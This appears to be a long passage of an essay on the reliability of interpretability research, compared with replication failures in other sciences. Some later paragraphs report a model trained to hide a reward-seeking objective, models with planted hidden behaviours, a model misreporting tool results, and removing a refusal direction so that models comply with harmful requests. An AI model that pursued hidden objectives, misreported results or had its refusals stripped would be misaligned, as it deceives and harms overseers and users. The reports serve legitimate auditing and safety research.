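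The cat-and-car neuron shows how hard this is to settle. "V-shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers pool tables and bullet trains. But the neuron's activation alone still doesn't show whether the network has detected a cat. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as a single thing and on how many weak activations he includes. One neuron's strongest activations, for example, concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones concern other voyages and steam engines. He says he kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

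People are also good at finding something that two pictures have in common. One control would be to mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as a single neuron's, and count how often the same auditors find one main job. If they often did, the 90 per cent figure would reflect the auditors' skill at finding similarities more than it reflects how the network works.

The comparison with 2023 is even weaker. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, and the jump to 90 per cent attracted a lot of attention. But the 1.7 per cent figure came from a stricter test on an older model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and for 5,203 of them the explanation captured more than half the variation in activity. A neuron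 can have an obvious main function and still fail that test if the explanation can't predict how strongly it will respond to each word.

Cammarata has since returned to the same model, GPT-2 XL, and judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The comparison now uses the same network, but the tests still differ. Repeating the 2023 test with explanations written by today's models would show how much of the difference comes from better tools.

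Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions on his blog, thezvi, also concluded that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent was not a like-for-like comparison. He thought the work was valuable but overstated in places. One commentator he quotes noticed that the most excited responses came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field called the essay "fine".

### Checks by other researchers

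Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are readable, and it published both texts itself, so outside evidence matters. Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had represented neurons by a layer's output instead of the activations inside the layer. The case against neurons therefore rested partly on a weak baseline. Weak baselines had also made SAEs look better than they were at probing and steering.

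*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), by two researchers connected with Anthropic, is the closest thing to an outside check on the Goodfire claims. It compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate what a layer of neurons does, using only a few active features at a time. The researchers used an automated test of how easily one unit's activating texts could be distinguished from another's in a layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B model. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on activations from the whole range. This supports Tigges and colleagues on strong activations and Nanda on incomplete meanings.

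Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points. Even with a million features available, only about 22,000 appeared in both members of a pair. Roughly half of these closely matched one of the layer's 20,480 neuron poles, so many of the transcoders' most reliable features nearly duplicated neurons that researchers could have studied directly.

But neurons did very badly on some concepts. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron. The model used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons gave a cleaner "red". SAEs have given similar results in InceptionV1, Cammarata's own example. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they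 found curve detectors not visible in individual neurons and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used other models and only automated measures, so they did not repeat Cammarata's audit. They also thank Tigges, the companion paper's lead author, for help. As of November 2026, no outside group seems to have repeated the audit of Qwen3-32B, although the model's weights are public.

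### More than one useful unit

If Cammarata is right about the two famous examples, researchers adopted superposition partly on evidence that they had misread, and didn't notice for six years. He had seen the pictures for the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what they had in common. Once the field had an explanation for messy neurons and a tool for working around them, few people had a reason to look at the neurons again. Studying a different unit still helped researchers find the missing curve detectors and develop better ways of tracing circuits, some of which now work on neurons too.

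Readable neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a network. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and they all add their outputs to a shared list of 1,600 numbers that later layers use. At most 1,600 directions in that list can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs would have to overlap even if every neuron had a single, separate meaning.

A complete list of neuron meanings also wouldn't explain what neurons do together. In a fanciful example from Nanda, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A readout that depends on combinations, like the one in the lever task, can't be understood from a separate description of each cell.

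Another Goodfire team has started to look for such groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly mattered together across ten million prompts. One group of six, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six badly disrupted the model's predictions. The predictions barely changed when the team removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping the six and four others that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Yet in a follow-up test with only these ten neurons kept, removing any one of the six made hardly any difference, because the others compensated. A researcher who disabled neurons one at a time, as Jonas and Kording did with transistors, could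 conclude that none of the six mattered.

Such groups accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for random groups. The search could have missed many others, since it covered only the last position in each prompt and allowed no overlap between groups found at the same setting. For the other prompts, about 90 per cent, we still don't know whether the right unit is a neuron, a small group of neurons or something more spread out.

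## What separated work that matured from work that collapsed?

Comparisons between sciences also depend on whether the unit is a whole field or a single programme, so the last column of the table lists outcomes separately where programmes in the same field fared differently. In the table, a "better instrument" is a way of measuring that earlier researchers lacked, and an "outside user with a stake" is someone who loses money, time or health if the findings are wrong.

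| Case | Real effect present | Better instrument available | Cheap null model | Pooled data and shared standards | Outside user with a stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | Strong for functions people share, very weak for personality | Partly (longer scans, huge cohorts) | Yes, once laboratories shared resting scans | Yes, though small samples remain common | Surgeons | Matured for shared functions; small studies of personality failed |
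| Candidate genes and GWAS | Yes, thousands of tiny ones | Yes (genotyping arrays) | Yes (the rest of the genome) | Yes | Drug companies | Candidate genes collapsed; GWAS matured |
| Ego depletion | Tiny or none | No | No | Only in the final tests | No | Central effect failed; some defenders remain |
| Social priming | Not in the famous experiments | No | No | Only in the final tests | No | Collapsed |
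| Cancer signatures | Yes, largely cell division | No | Yes (random gene sets) | Partly | Doctors and patients | Two tests matured; the Duke signatures collapsed |
| Preclinical biology | Sometimes | No | No | Rarely | Drug companies, mostly in private | Still useful, still unreliable |
| Machine learning | Yes, often large | Yes (faster computers, more data) | Yes (untrained networks) | Yes | Engineers | Methods matured; explanations lagged |

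Every field in the table is still active. Psychologists still study self-control, and geneticists still study depression. Several programmes failed, however, so how well work seems to survive correction depends on whether we count fields or programmes. This is partly a matter of definition, because a field is a set of questions, which no experiment can refute, while a programme relies on a particular method or answer. Survival is also weak evidence of quality. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that training, funding and prestige can keep a framework in use when better ones are possible.

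Null models and pooled data mainly affected how soon researchers found out whether they were wrong. Pooling gave geneticists hundreds of associations with depression, but psychologists who pooled their efforts on ego depletion found almost no effect. Comparisons with random gene sets exposed a mistake in cancer research but didn't produce a useful test. Outside users help because they care whether a finding works, regardless of who made it. But the wealthy users of preclinical biology mostly kept their results to themselves.

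### Careers and incentives

Many reformers blame poor methods on the way scientists build careers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that such methods can spread even if every scientist is honest. Quick, small studies produce more publishable results, so people who run them are more likely to get jobs and train students, who learn the same habits. In a computer model of competing laboratories, selection for high output made methods worse, and replication slowed the decline but did not stop it.

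Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and did not rise over the period, although a well-known article had pointed out the problem in 1962. This fits their theory, but they acknowledge it is not conclusive.

Human genetics is the main evidence that incentives are not a complete explanation. Geneticists who searched whole genomes competed for much the same jobs and grants as those who had studied candidate genes, yet the whole-genome findings were far more reliable. Leading journals had come to expect a strict statistical threshold and a replication, so a laboratory could no longer get ahead by publishing flukes. This fits the logic of the model, but it also means that a field can become reliable without changing how universities hire. *Open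 science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* describes a later model in which open practices and partly random funding also slow the spread of bad methods, though a model is weaker evidence than a field trial.

Incentives also do little to explain differences within a field. Cognitive and social psychologists work in the same departments, but findings in cognitive psychology replicated about twice as often.

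### Unlikely hypotheses

Low priors and lenient thresholds are another possible explanation. For candidate genes, Pollanen assumes a prior of 0.02 and power of 0.50, which gives about five false positives for every true one. But Pollanen chose these values to be consistent with the programme's known failure, so the result isn't independent evidence for the explanation. The success of the stricter genome-wide threshold is better evidence.

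Breast cancer signatures don't fit this account. Most random gene sets predicted survival, so the hypothesis that a given set would predict it was very likely true before testing. Researchers were wrong about what the associations meant, and a stricter threshold would not have corrected that mistake.

*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* objects that dividing hypotheses into true and false was a simplification for teaching, and that people now use it to dismiss whole literatures. If ego depletion has an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, for example, it counts as "true" in Pollanen's formula, but an effect that small is a failure by the standards of the people who proposed it.

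### Weak theory and poor measurement

In 1978 the psychologist Paul Meehl complained that theories in the softer parts of psychology were rarely refuted or confirmed, and that people simply lost interest in them. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in 2019 that psychologists have trouble recognising implausible results because they lack a general theory that predicts which results to expect. In *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, Haeffel (2022) similarly complains that nearly all published hypotheses are supported, although science progresses by being wrong. Social priming and ego depletion fit this diagnosis well, since their defenders could reconcile almost any result with their theories.

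Genetics is again the awkward case, because researchers succeeded once they stopped using biological stories to choose genes and tested variants across the whole genome. But a story about serotonin is arguably not much of a theory, because it doesn't predict how large the effect should be. Genome-wide researchers had a quantitative theory, from R. A. Fisher's 1918 work, of how a continuous trait can arise from many small genetic effects. It explained why they needed such large samples, though they couldn't use it to choose which variants to test. Theory seems to have helped more with designing the search than with predicting its result.

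Poor measurement explains a good deal of the unreliability in brain imaging, but small studies of cortical thickness were also unreliable, even though researchers can measure thickness very consistently. Genome-wide studies of depression succeeded with cruder measures of the illness than the 2003 study of stress and the serotonin transporter gene used. Better measurement can reveal an effect that bad measurement hid or shrank, but it can't make a weak relationship strong.

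### Was there anything to find?

Work seems to have needed more than real effects to mature. Candidate-gene research had variants to find, but its methods could not find them. Preclinical biology also has real effects to find, and it has not become reliable. Both cases count against the simplest explanation, that work matured where there were real effects and collapsed where there were none, though it fits ego depletion and social priming.

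This explanation is also nearly circular, because work counts as mature only if its findings keep replicating, and findings rarely keep replicating unless the effects are real. The explanation can help predict which work will mature only if a different method has already provided evidence that the effects are real. Geneticists had such evidence from twin studies, which had shown that depression was partly inherited before anyone found a genetic variant linked to it. Brain imagers knew from patients with brain injuries that damage in particular places removes particular abilities, and pathologists already judged breast tumours partly by how many cells were dividing. The evidence for ego depletion, by contrast, came mostly from the same kind of short laboratory experiment that later failed to replicate.

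More than one of the five explanations can apply at once. Incentives, unlikely hypotheses and weak theory help explain why false findings accumulate, while poor measurement and the presence of real effects have more to do with whether researchers can replace them with true ones. Replication rates alone can't show how much each contributed. *Replication failures*, a blog analysis of 222 significant findings, estimates from the strength of the original evidence that 68 per cent of exact replications would succeed, but only about 42 per cent of the actual replications did. Flexible analysis in the original studies or differences between the originals and the replications could produce that gap.

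### Do registered reports work?

If incentives are a large part of the problem, changing what journals reward should change what they publish. Journals accept registered reports before the results are known, so researchers don't need to make a negative result look positive to get published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

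That difference is enormous, but the format may not have caused all of it. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, including published findings they want to check. In *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier presentation of the comparison, Scheel cautioned that the gap may be smaller for original research.

The 44 per cent figure also bears on the dispute about unlikely hypotheses. If the studies had power of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, about 46 per cent of their hypotheses must have been true. With Pollanen's prior of 0.10, even studies that detected every real effect would get positive results only 14.5 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough, because replications test published findings, which are more likely to be true than new ideas, and reviewers may have rejected the least plausible proposals. Still, it suggests that psychologists'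 hypotheses were more often true than Pollanen assumes, and that selective reporting caused more of the damage.

Later comparisons broadly agree with Scheel's. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related subjects with two ordinary articles. The registered reports had fewer supported hypotheses and more often shared their data and methods. In sport science, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for the first hypothesis in 70 per cent of registered reports and 86 per cent of ordinary articles, a difference that was not significant at 0.05 (p = 0.095). Across all hypotheses, the figures were 54 and 79 per cent, a clearly significant difference. But they found only ten registered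 reports, and hypotheses in the same article are not independent.

Fewer positive results do not by themselves mean better research. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a study that suggests the format may also improve quality, though it found little difference in how novel the questions were. Tim Errington, one of its lead authors, stressed that the study had not randomly assigned research to the format, so the cause was less certain than in a randomized trial. Nosek's *Randomized Trial of Registered Reports* (2022) proposed one.

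Preregistration is a weaker reform, in which researchers publish their plan in advance but the journal still sees the results before deciding whether to publish. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, the preregistered studies typically had larger samples but did not have a lower share of positive results. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 preregistered studies had fully followed their plans. Deciding on publication before the results are known may therefore matter more than the plan itself.

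Negative results should be published because readers can't interpret the positive ones without knowing how many attempts failed. Pollanen gives a weaker reason, which is that with a prior of 0.10 and power of 0.35, a non-significant result is right 93 per cent of the time and a significant one only 44 per cent. But someone who called every hypothesis false without doing any research would already be right 90 per cent of the time, so a non-significant result adds little. A significant result adds much more, because it raises the probability that a hypothesis is true from 10 to 44 per cent.

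### A retracted success story

In 2023 a team that included several leaders of psychology's reform movement appeared to have shown that good practice solves the problem of failed replications. In *High Replicability of Newly-Discovered Social-Behavioral Findings Is Achievable*, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open methods. When the laboratories repeated the studies, 86 per cent of the attempts succeeded. The team concluded that this justified confidence in such methods, and that earlier studies might have failed to replicate because they didn't follow them.

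*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the article in 2024, after a critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer prompted an investigation that took more than seven months. Jessica, who reviewed the case for the journal, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the notice, the article misdescribed what the project was designed to test and wrongly claimed that the team had preregistered the analyses behind its main conclusion. The team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had not reported all of its data and analyses.

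Jessica also found that the team had defined "discovery" inconsistently, sometimes as an effect in the pilot studies and sometimes as an effect in the larger confirmatory studies that followed. This matters because a pilot can screen out weak effects. If a laboratory tries many ideas and pursues only the most promising, those will replicate more often than its ideas in general, whatever methods it uses. She looked for preregistrations of the pilots and found only a handful.

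The retraction doesn't show that large samples and open methods are useless. But even if the team had reported everything correctly, the article could not have shown that these practices caused the high success rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working without them.

Newer evidence on the literature as a whole shows no clear improvement. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)*, from the SCORE project, describes replications of findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the success rate did not vary significantly with publication year (p = 0.14). Psychology's reforms began in the early 2010s, so a rapid effect might have appeared by 2018, but a slower one might not have, because registered reports were still rare and the project had only about 16 papers per year.

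### Seven famous cases

Anyone who fills in the table today has the benefit of hindsight. In 2013, ego depletion still had an impressive literature behind it, while the genome-wide search for depression variants had found nothing. Judged by the evidence for real effects, ego depletion would have looked like the much stronger programme, even though it was about to fail and the search for depression variants was about to succeed.

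The cases are also in the table because they are famous. The table leaves out fields that never tested their findings. It also leaves out programmes that researchers quietly dropped, which is how Meehl thought theories in soft psychology usually ended. So nobody can use the table to estimate how often corrected work recovers.

Seven cases are too few to separate the factors. Five columns of yes-or-no answers allow 32 combinations, and many rules will fit our seven cases. "Work with an outside user matures" and "work with an easy-to-run null model matures" give the same prediction for every row except preclinical biology, so only that case can distinguish them. Some factors also arrived together. Within a few years, geneticists got cheap arrays, a strict threshold, pooled samples and journals that expected replication, and nobody can say how well any one of these would have worked alone. Better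 instruments and demanding users plausibly help work mature, but the table is only weak evidence for this.

A conclusion that needs only one example is safer than a general rule, which a single exception can refute. Research on ego depletion and candidate genes shows that hundreds of studies can appear to confirm an effect that is tiny or absent. Genetics shows that a field can recover after one of its most popular programmes has failed, without first reforming scientific careers. The two breast cancer tests show that a prediction can be reliable and useful without explaining the disease.

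For both successes and failures, the most convincing evidence came when researchers fixed a claim in advance and tested it on new data, with a sample large enough to detect the effect. This was true of the 70-gene test, the variants for depression, and ego depletion. Such tests don't predict which programmes will succeed, but where they are rare, as in preclinical biology, researchers can build on a finding for years without learning whether it is true.

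## Which of those conditions does interpretability meet?

Interpretability researchers have better instruments than researchers had in most of the earlier cases. On a model whose weights are public, they can read every activation exactly, change any of them and run the model again on the same input. Brain imagers can't switch off a chosen set of cells in a volunteer. Null models are also easy to produce in interpretability.

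Repeating an analysis often takes little computing, too. According to Shi and colleagues, training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a small chess-playing network takes less than a day on one graphics processor, and evaluating it takes under five minutes. The computing required rises steeply for larger models. Google's public collection of more than 400 SAEs took over a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3.

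But perfect measurements can still fit several incompatible explanations. This problem, non-identifiability, is the main condition that interpretability fails to meet.

### When several explanations fit

One cause is underspecification, in which the data fit two explanations equally well. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model with a neuron that is active when the model chooses the masculine "el" for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to doctors, which would suggest bias, or just to men. Testing it on sentences about female doctors and male teachers would show which.

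Another cause is overdetermination, in which a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher keeps the units in it and sets the others to 0. Keeping only A, only B or both reproduces the network's output perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, which are interchangeable.

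Intervening on A and B shows which circuit is correct. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. The same experiment on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit containing both.

### Eighty-five circuits in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search almost completely. The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

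The team tested every circuit as a standalone network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations such as AND and OR, and found about 536 on average that were consistent with the activations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm's steps should. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with 159 such matches in total.

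When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, which is mildly encouraging because real models learn many tasks.

These counts treat circuits that differ by a single connection as separate explanations, so they don't measure how seriously the explanations disagree. The networks are also tiny, but in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but argue that someone needs to show why the problem would disappear in them.

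### Matching an algorithm to a random network

The search that starts with an algorithm relies on causal abstraction. Suppose a language model is given "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a drink to" and correctly continues with "Ann", a task known as indirect object identification. One possible algorithm is to find the repeated name and answer with the other. A researcher looks for the place where the model records which name is repeated, replaces that record with one from a sentence where the other name is repeated, and checks whether the answer switches. The score is the share of swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

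The record may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a map that translates the activations into separate variables. They make the swap there and translate the result back. The map is usually linear, which limits how much it can do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under a few assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input.

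The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from limited data. The experiments are more worrying. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, the maps scored 100 per cent on separate examples. A random network passes on information about the names, and a flexible map can probably compute the rest of the task itself. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

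Using linear maps therefore avoids this false result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some information is stored in other ways. A map that is too simple will miss that information, while one that is too flexible will find an algorithm that isn't there. Researchers who used probes had the same problem and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

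### Would more data help?

Larger samples solved many of geneticists' problems because chance was producing most of their false findings. More data would also help interpretability researchers whose results vary from one set of prompts to another. But it would not help in the example with units A and B, because the two units agree on every ordinary input, so adding more of those inputs would leave the same three circuits.

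Geneticists faced a similar limit with the FTO gene and needed laboratory experiments to overcome it. Interpretability researchers can do the equivalent experiments far more easily, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that adding new kinds of intervention can reduce but never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In the two-unit example, though, we already knew which units to change. In a large network, backup mechanisms may operate only in certain contexts, and we don't yet know how to find the interventions that would expose them.

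### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much reasonable choices of method change the conclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a company submits a circuit as part of that documentation, another competent analyst using the same tools should reach a compatible explanation.

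The study used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the task with the two names. Mahale preregistered a plan to vary seven choices, including how to find a circuit, how to disable everything outside it and how to measure its performance. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers.

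Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim, made in 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from early layers. The next most common, made in 28 per cent, was that it came from late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The 70 brain-imaging teams also reached conflicting conclusions from the same data, but their underlying maps were much more alike.

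| Pairs of analyses compared | Claims that differ (%) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2 |
| Same performance measure | 59.4 |
| Same circuit size | 27.5 |
| Same circuit size, with size left out of the claim | 27.1 |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3 |
| Random circuits of the same size, with size left out of the claim | 38.2 |

Much of the disagreement therefore came from circuit size. At a fixed size, the discovered circuits led to more consistent claims than random ones, so they carry some information about the model. This advantage came entirely from circuits with up to 200 connections. Among larger circuits, random ones were at least as consistent, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component and so nearly always leads to the same claim.

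The 73.2 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small got barely half of the examples right, so a careful analyst would reject them. But the 27.1 per cent figure understates disagreement, because it includes more than 2,600 very large circuits that all led to the same claim. Among circuits with 100 to 2,000 connections, two circuits of the same size disagreed 43 to 58 per cent of the time.

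The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. Mahale had planned a repeat on a Pythia model but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026. The surviving analyses are also unbalanced, since 52 per cent used the same one of the four performance measures. Fixing the performance measure helped more than fixing any of the other six choices, but claims still differed in most pairs, so no single standard would have solved the problem.

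### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check a method on networks whose mechanisms they already know. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of small networks that resemble language models and are trained to contain specified circuits. Researchers can score a circuit-finding method on how much of the right circuit it recovers. But a network built to contain a tidy circuit may be easier to explain than one whose internal workings were not supervised during training.

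SAEs have had mixed results on such tests. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, two popular types of SAE reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, they recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Another type of SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the equally common features, so the failure isn't inevitable. The experiment shows that accurate reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

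Chess offers a more natural test, because the position of every piece is known. The best SAEs trained on a chess-playing network scored 0.85 out of 1 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a random network. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the network contains some information that the SAEs missed. Even this test needed a control, because SAEs scored 0.52 at an early layer that contained little information about the board. The score was that high because many pieces were still on their starting squares, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers excluded those squares.

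Benchmarks without known answers are harder to trust. An audit of SAEBench, a popular set of tests for SAEs, built an artificial SAE from correct features, and one of the benchmark's scores ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary SAEs. Rerunning an evaluation with a different random seed typically changed some scores by 0.2 per cent and others by 23 per cent. Only 7 of 34 versions of the scores distinguished similar SAEs better than chance.

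Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers report uncertainty or use a null model, as the salmon team counted how many brain-imaging papers corrected for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers usually report a causal-abstraction score as a single number, even though they estimate it from a limited sample of swaps.

### Who depends on the results?

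Companies that use probes to monitor their models have a direct stake in whether the probes work. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting attempts to use its Gemini models in cyberattacks, and said their findings had informed monitors already in use. Existing probes often failed when moved from short texts to long ones, and new designs partly fixed this problem. Combining a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

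Auditing is a harder test of interpretability. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. This is strong evidence that audits can work, because the answer was fixed in advance and the teams could not adjust their explanation to fit it.

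The result is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had the model's training data as well as its weights, and they used data searches and behavioural tests as well as SAEs. The unsuccessful team had neither weights nor data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered.

AuditBench, released by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues in 2026, allows a closer comparison by having an AI agent investigate 56 models with different sets of tools. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. The most effective tools used another language model to write varied prompts for the suspect model, without access to its internals. Some tools worked well alone but did not help the agent, perhaps partly because it used them badly.

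Interpretability work now also appears in system cards, the reports that companies publish about the capabilities and risks of new models. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described tracing circuits to try to find out why the model sometimes misreported the result a tool had returned. Such work can give a developer something to investigate, but outsiders can't easily judge whether the explanation is right because they can't repeat the analysis.

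### Closed models and retired models

The same is true of several prominent research findings. Shi and colleagues point to a 2026 report by Wes Gurnee and colleagues on how proprietary models represent concepts internally. Gurnee's team isolated a component that accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's representation. When they replaced it with the corresponding component of another concept, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the rest of the representation. The experiment has a sensible control and a large effect, but Shi and colleagues found no replication.

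Even the behaviour of a closed model can become impossible to check. In July 2025, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration 14 months earlier. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, so it could still repeat the work or let others do so.

GPT-2 is still publicly available, so Mahale could re-examine in 2026 a behaviour that other researchers had explained in 2022. But it is far smaller and less capable than the models people now want to understand. Geneticists could spend 15 years adding people to studies of the same variants, whereas a circuit found in one model may have no counterpart in its successor. Researchers therefore have to look for it again in the new model before they can build on the finding.

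## Is interpretability a progressive research programme?

Researchers who have to look for each circuit again in every new model can work for years without learning much that lasts. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell whether a line of research is advancing or merely continuing, based on what researchers do when a prediction fails.

### Neptune and Mercury

In Lakatos's account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers refuse to give up, and a protective belt of lesser assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Newtonian astronomers treated Newton's laws of motion and gravity as their hard core, and their protective belt included assumptions about the number of planets and their masses.

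Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes predict new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. For example, by the 1840s Uranus was clearly not following the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

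Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from Newtonian predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution. He proposed a planet or a group of small bodies close to the Sun. Later astronomers suggested a cloud of dust instead. These proposals could account for Mercury's orbit, but they led to no confirmed discovery. Newtonian astronomy was degenerating on this problem, which was Lakatos's word for research that explains its failures afterwards without successfully predicting anything new.

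Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, argued in 1973 that a fact is new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. By this definition, Mercury's orbit was a new fact for Einstein's theory of gravity, which explained it in 1915, even though astronomers had known about the problem for over half a century. This broader definition suits interpretability, because researchers usually study behaviour they have already seen.

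Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test sets no deadline for abandoning a programme. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers first measured such a shift in 1838, almost 300 years after he published it. If researchers may wait that long, the test can never show that they should stop, and any fixed deadline would be arbitrary. Lakatos accepted that researchers can rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing. He also thought that journals and funders could reasonably refuse to support it.

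### What is the hard core?

Interpretability researchers have never agreed on a hard core. The broadest candidate is that networks contain mechanisms people can understand. Almost nothing could refute this, because researchers can blame any failure on their methods. A narrower candidate is that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. An even narrower one is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or something like it, can recover all of those features.

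A failure of SAEs is much more serious for researchers who joined the field to find a complete list of features than for those who think the hard core is the existence of understandable mechanisms. The second group can treat SAEs as part of the protective belt and replace them with little loss.

### Predictions that came true

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives a good example of a successful prediction. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. Removing it had the predicted effect in 13 open models, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Other researchers have since found several directions that control refusal,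 so the claim of a single direction was too strong.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested a more ambitious theory on Anthropic's Claude models. People are aware of only a little of what their brains do. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts deliberately planning where to go shopping with the brain activity that adjusts our posture. One theory in neuroscience holds that we become aware of information when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in Claude.

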